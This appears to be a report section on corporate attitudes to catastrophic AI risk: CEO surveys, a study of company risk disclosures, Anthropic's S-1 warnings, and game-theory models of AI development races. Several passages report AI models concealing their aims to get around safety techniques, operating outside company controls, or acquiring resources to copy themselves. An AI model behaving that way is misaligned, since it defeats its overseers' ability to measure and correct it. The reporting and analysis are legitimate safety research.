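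| Survey | Who answered | What they had to judge | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCG, in World Economic Forum | 640 chief executives; published January | Their optimism about AI compared with a year earlier | 82% more optimistic |
| Annual survey, The Conference Board | More than 750 chief executives, among over 1,700 executives worldwide; published January | AI's effect on their own company in 2026 | 30% expected a negative effect; 38% in the US |
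| Oliver Wyman Forum, in Kreacic and colleagues | 415 chief executives worldwide; 12 January to 13 March | The top three threats to their business over three years | 57% chose the economy; 27% or 33% chose AI deployment (the published figures conflict) |
| Confidence survey, in Peck | 131 chief executives of Fortune 500 companies; 21 September to 5 October | Their top concerns related to AI | 94% named cybersecurity |
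| KPMG, in Lichtenberg | 400 chief executives of large US companies; published October | What will affect their organisation's prosperity over three years | 85% named cybercrime and cyber insecurity |

These questions are all about a company's prospects or its leader's mood, and none covers more than the next three years. The KPMG wording also does not measure severity, because a chief executive who expects a few costly incidents and one who expects ruin would both say that cybercrime will "affect" prosperity.

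The chief executives in the KPMG survey did connect cyber risk with AI. Among them, 78% gave AI-powered deception and targeted attacks as a reason for spending more on cyber defences, and 73% cited the danger to data and privacy from their own AI agents. These are smaller, company-level forms of the misuse that worries Amodei, and the executives who named them may or may not think anything worse could follow.

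Respondents to Oliver Wyman's survey had to choose risks from a fixed list that included supply chains, the climate transition and civil unrest (chosen by only 4%). A chief executive worried about existential risk from AI could have chosen "AI deployment", which also covered worries about a failed software project, or "other", which 1% chose. Forty-five percent of respondents put AI deployment among their top three opportunities.

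### The same executives, a different question

By January 2026, BCG had reported that the overwhelming majority of chief executives were more optimistic about AI than a year earlier, and the Conference Board had reported that nearly a third expected it to hurt their companies that year. These findings are compatible because BCG asked how feelings had changed, while the Conference Board asked about damage within twelve months. An executive might well have become more hopeful about AI and still expect a rival to use it better.

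The Conference Board's quarterly survey that February shows how easily a business worry can sound like an existential one. The Conference Board's *US CEO Confidence* reported that AI and new technology rose to the top of the list of industry risks, while confidence among the 142 chief executives jumped from 48 to 59, where anything above 50 is positive. CIO Dive (2026) reported that 60% ranked AI as "the leading risk" to their industry, but 59% chose geopolitical instability and 56% cyber risk, so respondents must have been able to name more than one. CIO Dive explained the AI risk as a matter of investment, because a company that spends too little may fall behind its rivals and one that spends too much may disappoint its shareholders. The headline of Inc. Arabia's *60 percent of CEOs fear AI more than war* (2026) suggests a much darker fear, but the article gives the same explanation.

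A few months later the Conference Board asked chief executives how much AI would change their industry. According to Constellation Research's *CEO confidence tanks in Q2, but capex plans steady*, 56% expected a moderate impact that would not transform it. This answer is hard to reconcile with a belief that AI will soon be powerful enough to threaten humanity, although the question was not about humanity and some respondents may never have considered the two together.

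Chief executives were answering the Conference Board's October survey when Altman and Amodei gave their warnings to the Security Council on 23 September. EconoTimes' *U.S. CEO Confidence Index Falls to 46 as Economic Outlook Weakens* (2026) reports that the index fell from 52 and that chief executives rated the risks from cybersecurity, AI and geopolitics as more intense than before. The Conference Board's chief economist attributed the fall in confidence to international tensions and higher oil costs, and 89% of the chief executives still planned to maintain or increase their capital spending. The survey did not ask about extinction, so it does not show whether the warnings had reached the people running America's largest companies.

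### How far ahead executives plan

Chief executives in the 2026 Oliver Wyman survey said they spent half of their planning time on periods of less than a year, up from 43% in 2025. Kreacic and colleagues present the increase as a sign that time horizons are shrinking, but part of it may come from a change in who answered. The 2025 group consisted of 165 heads of companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange (Oliver Wyman Forum, *The CEO Agenda 2025*, 2025), whereas the 2026 group was more than twice as large and included private companies. In 2026 the heads of small companies spent 54% of their planning time on the coming year, while those at the largest companies spent 42%, almost the same as the 2025 average.

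On average, chief executives spent only about a fifth of their planning time on periods of five years or more. The share was 27% in energy and utilities, where a power station can run for decades, but 16% in technology, media and telecoms, the lowest of any industry. If the 34% in the Yale poll were thinking of a disaster eight or ten years away, most chief executives spend little time planning for that period.

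A short planning horizon is different from indifference to distant losses, which depends on how people discount the future. It also only partly explains a lack of planning, because a chief executive who believed Amodei's January forecast that powerful AI was perhaps only a year or two away would have had to start thinking about it almost at once.

### A better question

A useful survey question would say what counts as a catastrophe, set a date and ask for a probability. It might read:

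> How likely is it that, by the end of 2036, AI will cause (a) a disaster that kills at least a million people but that humanity survives; (b) human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects? For each, choose one: impossible; possible, but below 0.1%; 0.1% to just under 1%; 1% to just under 10%; 10% to just under 50%; 50% or more; don't know.

The survey should then repeat the question for the end of 2100, to include people who think the danger is real but distant. Some executives are willing to give numbers. Sonnenfeld and Henriques cite Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI will go "really, really badly". That phrase could cover anything from a depression to extinction, so the question has to define the outcome.

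People are poor at judging small probabilities, and some will pick an option near the middle of the list. Asking the same question about pandemics and nuclear war would help show whether respondents who answer 5% for AI give 5% for every frightening risk. It would also help to give a random half of the sample the Yale options of five years, ten years and never. If many more people in that half chose five or ten years than people in the other half put the chance above 0.1%, that would suggest much of the original 42% came from people who thought extinction possible but extremely unlikely.

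A survey's sponsor should choose companies at random from a list of all those above a certain size and publish how many refused to answer. Ideally the sponsor would be a university or statistics office that doesn't sell advice on AI.

Finally, each chief executive should have to say what, if anything, the company has changed in the past year because of the risk, since executives can know of a risk without acting on it. For example, 62% of the chief executives KPMG surveyed said they knew that quantum computers may one day break the encryption that protects company data, but did not yet treat this as a priority. Only 4% had a plan in place.

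## What companies tell investors and the public in formal documents

Executives can speak much more freely about AI in surveys and at conferences than in securities filings, where investors can sue a company that misleads them. The website The State of AI drew this contrast in September 2026, when Anthropic was about to publish its S-1 filing. It argued that Anthropic had been able to discuss existential risk for five years with unusually few consequences, and that the subject had even helped to set its products apart. Now the company had to describe the same risk in a document that its officers and directors would sign and that large banks would underwrite.

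### What the law encourages companies to write

The US Securities Act of 1933 lets people who buy newly issued shares sue the company, its directors and its underwriters if the offering document misstates or omits a material fact, meaning one that a reasonable investor would care about when deciding whether to buy. Investors can also sue over annual reports, but they usually have to prove more, such as an intention to deceive. Companies face much less liability for a web page about responsible AI.

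Under these rules, omitting a risk is more dangerous for a company than exaggerating one. Investors have grounds to sue if the company leaves out a danger that later materializes, but hardly anyone loses money because of a warning about one that never does. Lawyers therefore include almost every hazard they can think of.

The materiality test also focuses on investors. A company must report what could reduce the value of its shares, and harm to other people counts only if it leads to lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation. Extinction fits this test badly because it would make the shares worthless but leave no shareholders to sue. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) called the end of civilisation "a doozy of a risk factor" and raised the question of how lawyers for Anthropic and OpenAI would word it.

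### How MIT FutureTech read 539 documents

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined which AI risks 200 large companies acknowledge in writing. Nobody had checked this systematically for most large companies before. The researchers, most of them at the research group MIT FutureTech, took the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value on 15 December 2025 and added 100 drawn at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000.

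In January and February 2026 the researchers searched each company's website, used AI agents to look for anything the search had missed, and retrieved an annual report for every company. A language model sorted the 13,999 search results by relevance, and a person made the final decision on each. In June the researchers emailed the companies and invited them to correct the record. The emails reached 173 companies, and 16 replied. About two-fifths of the 539 documents in the final collection were annual reports, and the rest included sustainability reports, AI principles and corporate policies. Much of the collection therefore did not have to meet the standard of a securities filing.

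The researchers then searched the documents for 165 terms, from "AI" to "reward hacking", and found 7,085 passages. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to classify whether each passage acknowledged a risk from AI and, if so, which of the 24 risks in an existing MIT catalogue it concerned. They counted a company as acknowledging a risk if it recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response.

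To check the model, people independently coded a random sample of 500 passages. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. On whether a passage acknowledged any risk, the model and the human coders scored between 0.64 and 0.88, depending on the coder, while pairs of human coders scored between 0.43 and 0.72. The model agreed with the human coders at least as well as they agreed with each other, but the human scores show that people often disagree about whether a passage acknowledges any risk. A human reviewer made the final decision for every company and every risk.

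### What the largest companies acknowledged

Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. Among the 1,000 largest, an estimated 62% acknowledged none (95% confidence interval 54% to 70%). The table lists the risks closest to catastrophe, with discrimination for comparison. "General-purpose developers" are the 13 companies in the top 100 that build models usable for many tasks. The last column comes from a separate panel of experts, who assumed that nobody would take further measures against AI risks.

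| Risk | Top 100 companies | Top 1,000 (estimate) | General-purpose developers | Experts' chance of severe or catastrophic harm by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 18.5% | 85% | 39.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 16.1% | 62% | 50.0% |
| False information | 16% | 8.8% | 46% | 51.9% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% | 0.4% | 31% | 53.9% |
| Misalignment | 2% | 0.2% | 15% | 39.3% |
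| Race between developers | 0% | 0.9% | 0% | 53.4% |
| Concentration of power | 0% | 0.0% | 0% | 49.6% |

The 35% figure for weapons and cyberattacks isn't good evidence of widespread concern about catastrophe, because the category is broad enough to include both biological weapons and the warning in PepsiCo's annual report that AI might help attackers write malware. Many of the 35% were probably thinking of ordinary cybercrime, such as the theft of customer data.

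The two companies that acknowledged misalignment were Alphabet, which owns Google, and IBM. In its 2024 safety framework, Alphabet mentioned the risk of systems "acting adversarially against humans" and said that protecting against it might require further measures. IBM's guide to AI agents listed deceptive tactics among the ways an agent could depart from human values. All four companies that acknowledged dangerous capabilities were also general-purpose developers. Alphabet described a model that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself, and Amazon described automated AI research that could speed up the making of weapons. The passages that Saeri and colleagues print for misalignment and dangerous capabilities all come from safety frameworks and guides, not annual reports.

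Some companies' formal documents differ from what their leaders have said in public. Warren Buffett has likened AI to nuclear weapons, but the coders found none of the 24 risks in the documents of his company, Berkshire Hathaway. JPMorgan, whose chief executive warned of civil unrest over lost jobs, was the only one of 21 large financial companies to acknowledge the risk to employment, but in its annual report it said only that technology such as AI "may lead to workforce displacement". Nvidia warned investors about undetected defects and unintended bias in AI products but acknowledged neither misalignment nor dangerous capabilities, which is consistent with Jensen Huang's view that safety is an engineering problem. Amazon expressed more concern in its document than its founder, Jeff Bezos, has in public.

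### How two companies become 0.2%

Nobody read the documents of all 1,000 companies, so the estimates in the third column depend on weighting. The researchers included every company in the top 100, so each of those represents only itself and has a weight of 1. The 100 companies in the random sample represent the 900 ranked from 101 to 1,000, so each has a weight of 9. For misalignment, two companies in the top 100 acknowledged the risk and none in the random sample did:

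(2 × 1 + 0 × 9) ÷ (100 × 1 + 100 × 9) = 2 ÷ 1,000 = 0.2%

The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2% to 2.9%. It cannot go lower because Alphabet and IBM already make two companies in 1,000. The upper limit comes from a statistical rule of thumb that if none of 100 randomly chosen companies has a feature, as many as 3% of the wider group might still have it. Three per cent of 900 is 27, and adding the two known companies makes 29 in 1,000, or 2.9%. The true number could therefore be more than ten times the estimate, although even 29 would be very few.

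The same arithmetic explains why the rate of acknowledging the race between developers is higher in the top 1,000 than in the top 100. One company in the random sample, the publisher Wolters Kluwer, wrote in an e-book that some vendors "may be tempted to cut corners" to stay competitive. That remark has a weight of 9, so it counts as 0.9% of the top 1,000. None of the 13 large developers acknowledged the race.

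### What the experts were rating

The severity ratings come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts conducted over three rounds in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings and reasons anonymously, read one another's answers and may then revise their own. The experts thought the most severe harms by 2030 would come from dangerous capabilities, the race between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, the concentration of power, and false information.

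Across the risks, expected severity and corporate acknowledgement showed no clear correlation. Spearman's rho, which compares two rankings and runs from 1 (identical order) to −1 (reversed order), was −0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.54 to 0.28. Companies may therefore be moderately less likely to mention the worst risks, or slightly more likely, but the interval rules out a close match between what companies write about and what worries the experts.

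The experts were rating harms that could fall far short of extinction, however. The panel counted harm as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, and a loss of a few hundred million dollars could count as severe. On that scale, misalignment and discrimination received almost the same score, 39.3% and 39.4%. A developer that wrote about discrimination and ignored misalignment therefore left out a risk that the panel rated about as high as the one it covered. But misalignment could lead to a loss of control, and the scale does little to distinguish such a risk because its top category includes everything above a million deaths. The definition of dangerous capabilities, the highest-rated risk, also mentions misaligned systems, so that score includes some of the concern about them.

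The percentages are better read as a ranking than as forecasts. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. If those risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. The risks overlap heavily, so the panel's answers do not imply a figure that high, and probably few of the experts would have accepted one close to it. The researchers describe the numbers as summaries of belief, not real-world frequencies.

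Top-100 companies were more likely to acknowledge a risk when experts rated their sector as more vulnerable to it. Each additional point on the five-point vulnerability scale went with a rise of 7.4 percentage points in the probability of acknowledgement. Higher ratings for responsibility were not associated with a similar rise. The experts gave general-purpose developers 4.9 out of 5 for responsibility for both misalignment and dangerous capabilities, and 4.8 for the race, yet most of these developers mentioned none of the three. A plausible explanation is that disclosure law focuses on risks to investors. A biased hiring tool can lead to a lawsuit next year, whereas most of the harm from an uncontrolled AI system would fall on people who own no shares in the company.

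### Silence and ignorance

The study's biggest gap is that it omits OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, none of which had listed shares when the researchers drew the sample. Its group of general-purpose developers is also broader than the name suggests, since it includes Apple, Salesforce and the telephone company China Mobile alongside Alphabet and Meta. The group has only 13 members, so one more company acknowledging misalignment would have raised the share from 15% to 23%. The researchers also left out the safety reports that developers publish with individual models, where they are most likely to discuss misalignment.

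A company that discloses no AI risk may still have studied one in private, and kept quiet perhaps to protect a commercial advantage or because its lawyers consider the danger immaterial. A company can also acknowledge a risk and do nothing about it. Of the top 100, 71 reported some measure against AI risks but only 68 acknowledged any risk, so at least three reported a measure without naming a risk it addressed. Companies seldom gave enough detail for the researchers to match a measure to a risk.

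The record also dates from early 2026, before the July intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and the executives' warnings to the Security Council. Some companies in the sample may have added a sentence or two since then.

An earlier study looked only at 10-Ks, the annual reports filed with the US securities regulator, rather than at a mixture of document types. According to Saeri and colleagues' summary, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues (2025) found that US companies were increasingly disclosing AI risks but wrote mainly about legal and competitive ones. The competitive risk in a 10-K is usually that a rival will use AI better, whereas in the MIT catalogue it is that companies trying to beat their rivals will release something unsafe. A manager who takes the first risk seriously has a reason to act in ways that increase the second.

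Saeri and colleagues want to standardise disclosure by having every large company report on a short list of common risks, plus others chosen according to its sector and its role in AI. They point to climate reporting, where British listed companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers once reporting became compulsory. The comparison is encouraging for AI risks that a company can count, such as fraud losses. It is weaker for misalignment, because companies have no unit comparable to tonnes of emissions for measuring the chance of losing control of a model.

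### What Anthropic told investors

In its S-1, published on 26 October 2026, the frontier developer Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share the concern (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The company mentioned misuse, weapons and highly autonomous systems as possible causes. In the MIT study's terms, Anthropic acknowledged misalignment and dangerous capabilities. It also acknowledged that AI could concentrate power and wealth within and between countries, a risk that none of the 100 largest companies had mentioned.

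The more informative admissions are about Anthropic's own work. Its models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. Anthropic warns in the filing that misaligned models could undermine that work, introduce weaknesses into the training of later models or operate outside the company's controls. If Claude helps build the tests for its successors, a fault in Claude could weaken the very tests meant to reveal it.

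Nolan also reports Anthropic's warning that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their aims, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". This is an awkward admission for a company whose reputation rests on safety, because it means that a good test result could become weaker evidence of alignment. Customers and regulators can quote it back to the company. The warning is much less like boilerplate than the general reference to humanity, which Amodei had already made in public many times.

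Elsewhere the filing presents dangers to the public as dangers to the business, as securities law encourages it to. Anthropic warns that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. The consequences it lists are safety incidents, regulatory intervention, reputational harm and damage to its business (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). It similarly warns that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident. Listing reputational harm seems odd for a disaster on that scale, but a risk factor has to explain how investors would lose money.

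In their letter to prospective shareholders, Anthropic's founders say the company exists in large part to help the world gain AI's benefits and "avoid its dangers". Ortutay notes that Anthropic presents the share sale as a step towards reducing those dangers. An investor who accepts this reasoning will see the warnings in the risk factors partly as a reason to buy.

### A danger that is also the business plan

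Anthropic's S-1 contains nine risk factors about safety, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a Chinese business report on the filing. Six of them concern AI itself, and their subjects include weapons development, cyberattacks, autonomous behaviour and recursive self-improvement.

The same process is central to Anthropic's strategy. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes the core business plan as "closing the loop", which he takes to mean recursive self-improvement, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals without it. There is nothing improper about listing one activity as both a plan and a risk. An oil company's filing might do the same with drilling and the danger of a spill, though it would not usually suggest that the company's product could threaten humanity. If Mowshowitz's summary is right, Anthropic has told investors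 that it must pursue one of the most dangerous developments it can foresee, and that holding back would severely damage its business.

The company has also committed to pay more than $530 billion for computing power over the next eight to ten years, according to Huxiu. The contracts include about $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft. Both Mowshowitz and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, give a total of about $800 billion. Huxiu's figure covers computing services and leases, so the higher one may include other kinds of contract.

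Even the lower figure, $530 billion, is large for a company of Anthropic's size. Spread evenly, it comes to between $53 billion and $66 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.6 billion, equivalent to about $46 billion a year. Third-quarter revenue, which Mowshowitz takes from Bloomberg, was $16.8 billion, equivalent to about $67 billion a year. Even at the third-quarter rate, the computing bill would take up most of the company's revenue, but Anthropic has about $131 billion in cash, enough to pay the bill for roughly two years if sales stopped.

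Amodei promised in his January essay that Anthropic would bear significant costs for safety. The company's computing contracts are consistent with that promise, since it could use the same chips for safety research or to serve existing customers. But the contracts indicate that its managers think Anthropic is unlikely to stop developing stronger models for several years. Signing them would otherwise be a serious risk, because the company would probably need the income from those models to pay.

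### Frank or understated?

Business reporters mostly found the S-1 astonishing. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called its warnings the "wildest IPO risk factors in history", and Nolan used almost the same words. A month earlier, Reuters had described the planned passage on existential risk as an "extraordinary warning" from a company hoping to profit from the technology. Reece (2026), a blogger who quoted the Reuters report, put the risk to humanity at 0% and said he was burned out on extreme rhetoric.

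Mowshowitz has the opposite complaint. He says the filing mentions existential risk only briefly, avoids saying who would cause it, and treats most alignment problems as ordinary technical matters. He thinks Anthropic wants to claim a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible, and that it plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

The two sides are judging the S-1 by different standards. It is highly unusual among corporate documents, since only two of the world's 100 largest companies acknowledged misalignment at all, but it is restrained compared with what people at Anthropic say elsewhere. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the probability of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, wrote in September that he put it above 10% within the decade. He added that the company did not yet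 have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, according to The State of AI. The passages that Nolan and Ortutay quote from the filing contain no probability and no admission as blunt as Hubinger's.

The lack of a probability for extinction is weak evidence of playing down the risk, because risk factors rarely give odds for anything, and publishing a figure would invite lawsuits over how the company arrived at it. The brevity of the discussion is stronger evidence. Anthropic's risk factors run to 93 pages, so its lawyers had room to explain at length why the company's own leaders take extinction seriously.

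Like the S-1, Anthropic's other public statements can make it hard to tell how large a risk the company has in mind. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), an essay by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares under his online name, describes a television interview in September in which the presenter asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Soares says that Amodei changed the subject, and that the closest he came to an answer was to call the chance of things going wrong "not all that high". Someone who puts the chance at 10% might honestly say this, but most listeners would probably have guessed a far smaller number.

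Mowshowitz is right that the filing understates the danger as Anthropic's own staff describe it, but his criticism applies more to the passage on extinction than to the rest. The admissions about concealed aims and declining measurement are specific and commercially unhelpful, and they describe changes the company says it has already seen in its models.

It is less clear how much credit Anthropic deserves for including the warning. After Hubinger and Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned in September, said publicly that AI could kill everyone, the company would have had trouble defending a filing that omitted the warning. But according to Parekh, Anthropic had submitted a confidential draft in June, three months before either man spoke. Companies have to publish such drafts before they begin marketing their shares, so comparing the versions could show whether the warning predates the two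 men's statements.

### SpaceX and the missing OpenAI filing

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, competes with Anthropic in AI and listed its shares in June 2026. Ortutay found that risk factors took up 38 of more than 250 pages in SpaceX's document and 93 of 335 in Anthropic's. That is at most 15% for SpaceX and 28% for Anthropic. Musk was warning about AI years before Anthropic existed, so SpaceX's shorter section might suggest that he has grown less worried or that his lawyers are less open about the risks than he is.

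Page counts cannot settle that, because they do not separate pages about AI from pages about rockets, lawsuits or tax. One plain paragraph on extinction would also matter more than 50 pages on everything else. Mills compared the number of words in several technology companies' risk factors and found about 69,800 in Anthropic's. Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers and poses no obvious existential risk, came second with 50,400. Meta's had 15,600, but it went public in 2012, as Facebook. Much of Anthropic's list covers ordinary risks, including the loss of key staff and a legal dispute with the Pentagon.

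OpenAI had also filed confidentially by June, and Parekh expects it to list its shares in 2027. Altman warned the Security Council that people could lose control of the future, but OpenAI has not yet published an S-1, so he has made no similar statement in a document for which investors could sue him.

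## Why a company that fears the risk may still not slow down

Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI could threaten humanity and has also committed more than $530 billion to computing power. A company can do both without anyone in it lying or acting irrationally. Its owners would bear only a small part of the loss from a catastrophe, and rivals may take any business it gives up by waiting.

### The loss that falls on other people

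Suppose a developer worth $900 billion can add $50 billion to its value by moving faster, but doing so adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy the company. The owners' expected loss is 1% of $900 billion, or $9 billion, so their expected net gain from speeding up is $41 billion. They would break even only if moving faster added about 5.6 percentage points to the risk.

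Society's loss is far larger than the company's. US policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so Jones (2025) calculates in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?* that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person. For roughly 340 million Americans, this is $34 trillion, almost 3,800 times the company's $9 billion, without counting people abroad or not yet born. Customers would also gain from faster AI, so the benefit to society is more than $50 billion, but it would have to be 680 times that amount to outweigh the risk.

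This is an externality, and limited liability makes it hard to correct. Shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares. A disaster that killed a million people would do $10 trillion of harm at the same value per life. Even if the victims won every lawsuit, the company could pay them only about nine cents for each dollar of harm. After an extinction, nobody would be left to sue. Bengio and colleagues point out that companies have even less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

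The threat of liability might still help prevent a catastrophe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), argues that misalignment would cause both survivable accidents and existential ones. A company that takes care to avoid lawsuits over the smaller accidents would therefore also reduce the chance of the largest. This is plausible if dangerous systems misbehave in small ways first, but less so if they behave well until they are powerful. Some economists and lawyers would also require companies to buy insurance so that they bear more of the cost. However, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that many AI companies worry more about falling behind competitors than about rare liability losses.

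### Executives and shareholders would die too

Counting the lives of the people involved barely changes the company's calculation, even though none of them would gain from a higher share price if everyone were dead. If 10,000 managers, employees and large shareholders each value their own life at $10 million, a 1% risk of death adds $1 billion to the expected loss. That raises the loss from $9 billion to $10 billion, against a gain of $50 billion.

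The calculation is very different when done for each person separately. Someone with $90,000 in the company's shares gains $5,000 from the extra speed, loses $900 in expected share value, and takes on a risk of death worth $100,000. Anyone who owns less than about $2.2 million of the shares should want the company to slow down. A founder whose 1% stake is worth $9 billion gains $410 million before counting the risk of death, and would have to value his own life at $41 billion to refuse. He might well value it that highly, because another $410 million would buy him little that he cannot already afford.

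The objection therefore has some force, but several things weaken it. Small shareholders have little say in how fast a company develops AI. A founder who slows down removes only his own company's contribution to the danger and still faces the danger from his rivals. He may also expect AI to save his life. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived an early-stage cancer. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Someone who believes that would expect slowing down to cause deaths as well.

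### Two companies in a race

Suppose two developers, A and B, are each worth $900 billion. If one races while the other goes slowly, the faster one takes $50 billion of business from the slower one. If both race, neither gains an advantage. Each developer that races adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe that destroys both companies. The table shows their expected values in billions of dollars, with A's first.

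| | B goes slowly | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A goes slowly | 900, 900 | 841.5, 940.5 |
| A races | 940.5, 841.5 | 882, 882 |

A does better by racing whether B goes slowly ($940.5 billion against $900 billion) or races ($882 billion against $841.5 billion). The same is true for B, so both race, and each ends up with $882 billion when it could have had $900 billion if both went slowly. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies the term to the leading AI companies. More than 1,200 of these companies' employees signed a petition saying that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any one company from slowing down alone.

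Amodei's September plan fits this pattern. Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators whatever its rivals did, but Umoh noted that the limits on speed depend on the whole industry. (Competition law may also forbid rivals to agree on such limits.)

The result changes if each racing developer adds more to the risk. At ten percentage points each, A would do better by going slowly whatever B did, and both would hold back without any agreement. With these payoffs, the change comes at about 5.3 points. Executives can therefore think the total risk is high and still race if they think their own company adds little to it. In *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher disputes the usual label and invites readers to try their own estimates of the chance of doom.

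Real companies can also watch each other and change speed. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that do this while safety improves at a fixed rate, g, measured as a fraction of the fastest possible speed of development. One more unit of capability raises a company's own profits by a proportion α and lowers its rival's by a smaller proportion β. Whenever the leading company is ahead of safety, a disaster may end both companies' profits. The effective hazard, λ, summarises how dangerous a permanent race would be. Three outcomes are possible:

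- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither company gains by changing course alone, and lasting joint restraint is not.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. At λ = 0.9, both companies would be better off pacing, but a company that slows down alone gives up its lead unless the other responds. The outcome then depends on what each company expects the other to do, so public commitments could affect it even if nobody enforces them.

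*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that greater danger makes racing rational in more situations. The two models differ mainly in what happens to the loser. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the slower company keeps earning profits unless disaster strikes, whereas in the other, nations expect certain doom if they come second. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption seems more realistic for companies, since one that comes second can usually stay in business. A government that fears a hostile power will get AGI first may not see second place that way.

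### More rivals, and what they know of each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

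A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster. A high μ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cut also makes disaster more likely by ε if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n, so the expected cost is ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the two are equal:

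εse/μ = ε/n, so s = μ/(en)

"Racing to the Precipice" models n teams competing to build AI first, each choosing how much safety to give up for speed. Enmity, e, measures how bad a team considers a rival's victory, and μ measures how much capability matters relative to safety in deciding who wins. When no team knows its own capability or its rivals', all teams choose complete safety if μ is at least en. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), which rises with the number of teams and with their enmity.

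If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take bigger risks. If every team knows every capability, the strongest team wins and chooses s = Δ/e, again up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. A narrow lead leaves little room for caution. With e = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
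|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More rivals and more knowledge usually raise the danger, but not always. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, more rivals can make the race safer. With enmity (e) at 0.5 and the importance of skill (μ) at 5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%, because a weak team taking risks is less likely to win against a larger field. When skill and enmity both matter little, it can also be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than to know only their own. The race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

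The danger depends heavily on the teams' enmity, e. In the payoff table for A and B, a company that loses the race keeps $850 billion and the winner has $950 billion, which corresponds to an e of about 0.1. Two teams with so little enmity, and no knowledge of their own or each other's capability, would choose complete safety unless μ were below about 0.2. The model is therefore alarming mainly when teams regard losing as nearly as bad as disaster.

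Some experimental evidence suggests that teams in a weak position take more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players' position in the race and their opponents' behaviour influenced how safely they played. But these findings came from exploratory analysis. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, so the experiment does not show how people treat a danger to everyone.

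Fudenberg and Koh disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about whether rivals should know about each other's progress. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company can develop a stronger system in secret and build a lead before its rival reacts. The longer a system stays hidden, the harder it is to sustain restraint at intermediate levels of risk. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose only once, so they can't punish a rival for speeding up. Real developers choose repeatedly, so Fudenberg and Koh's case for openness is stronger, as long as companies learn of a rival's progress early enough to respond.

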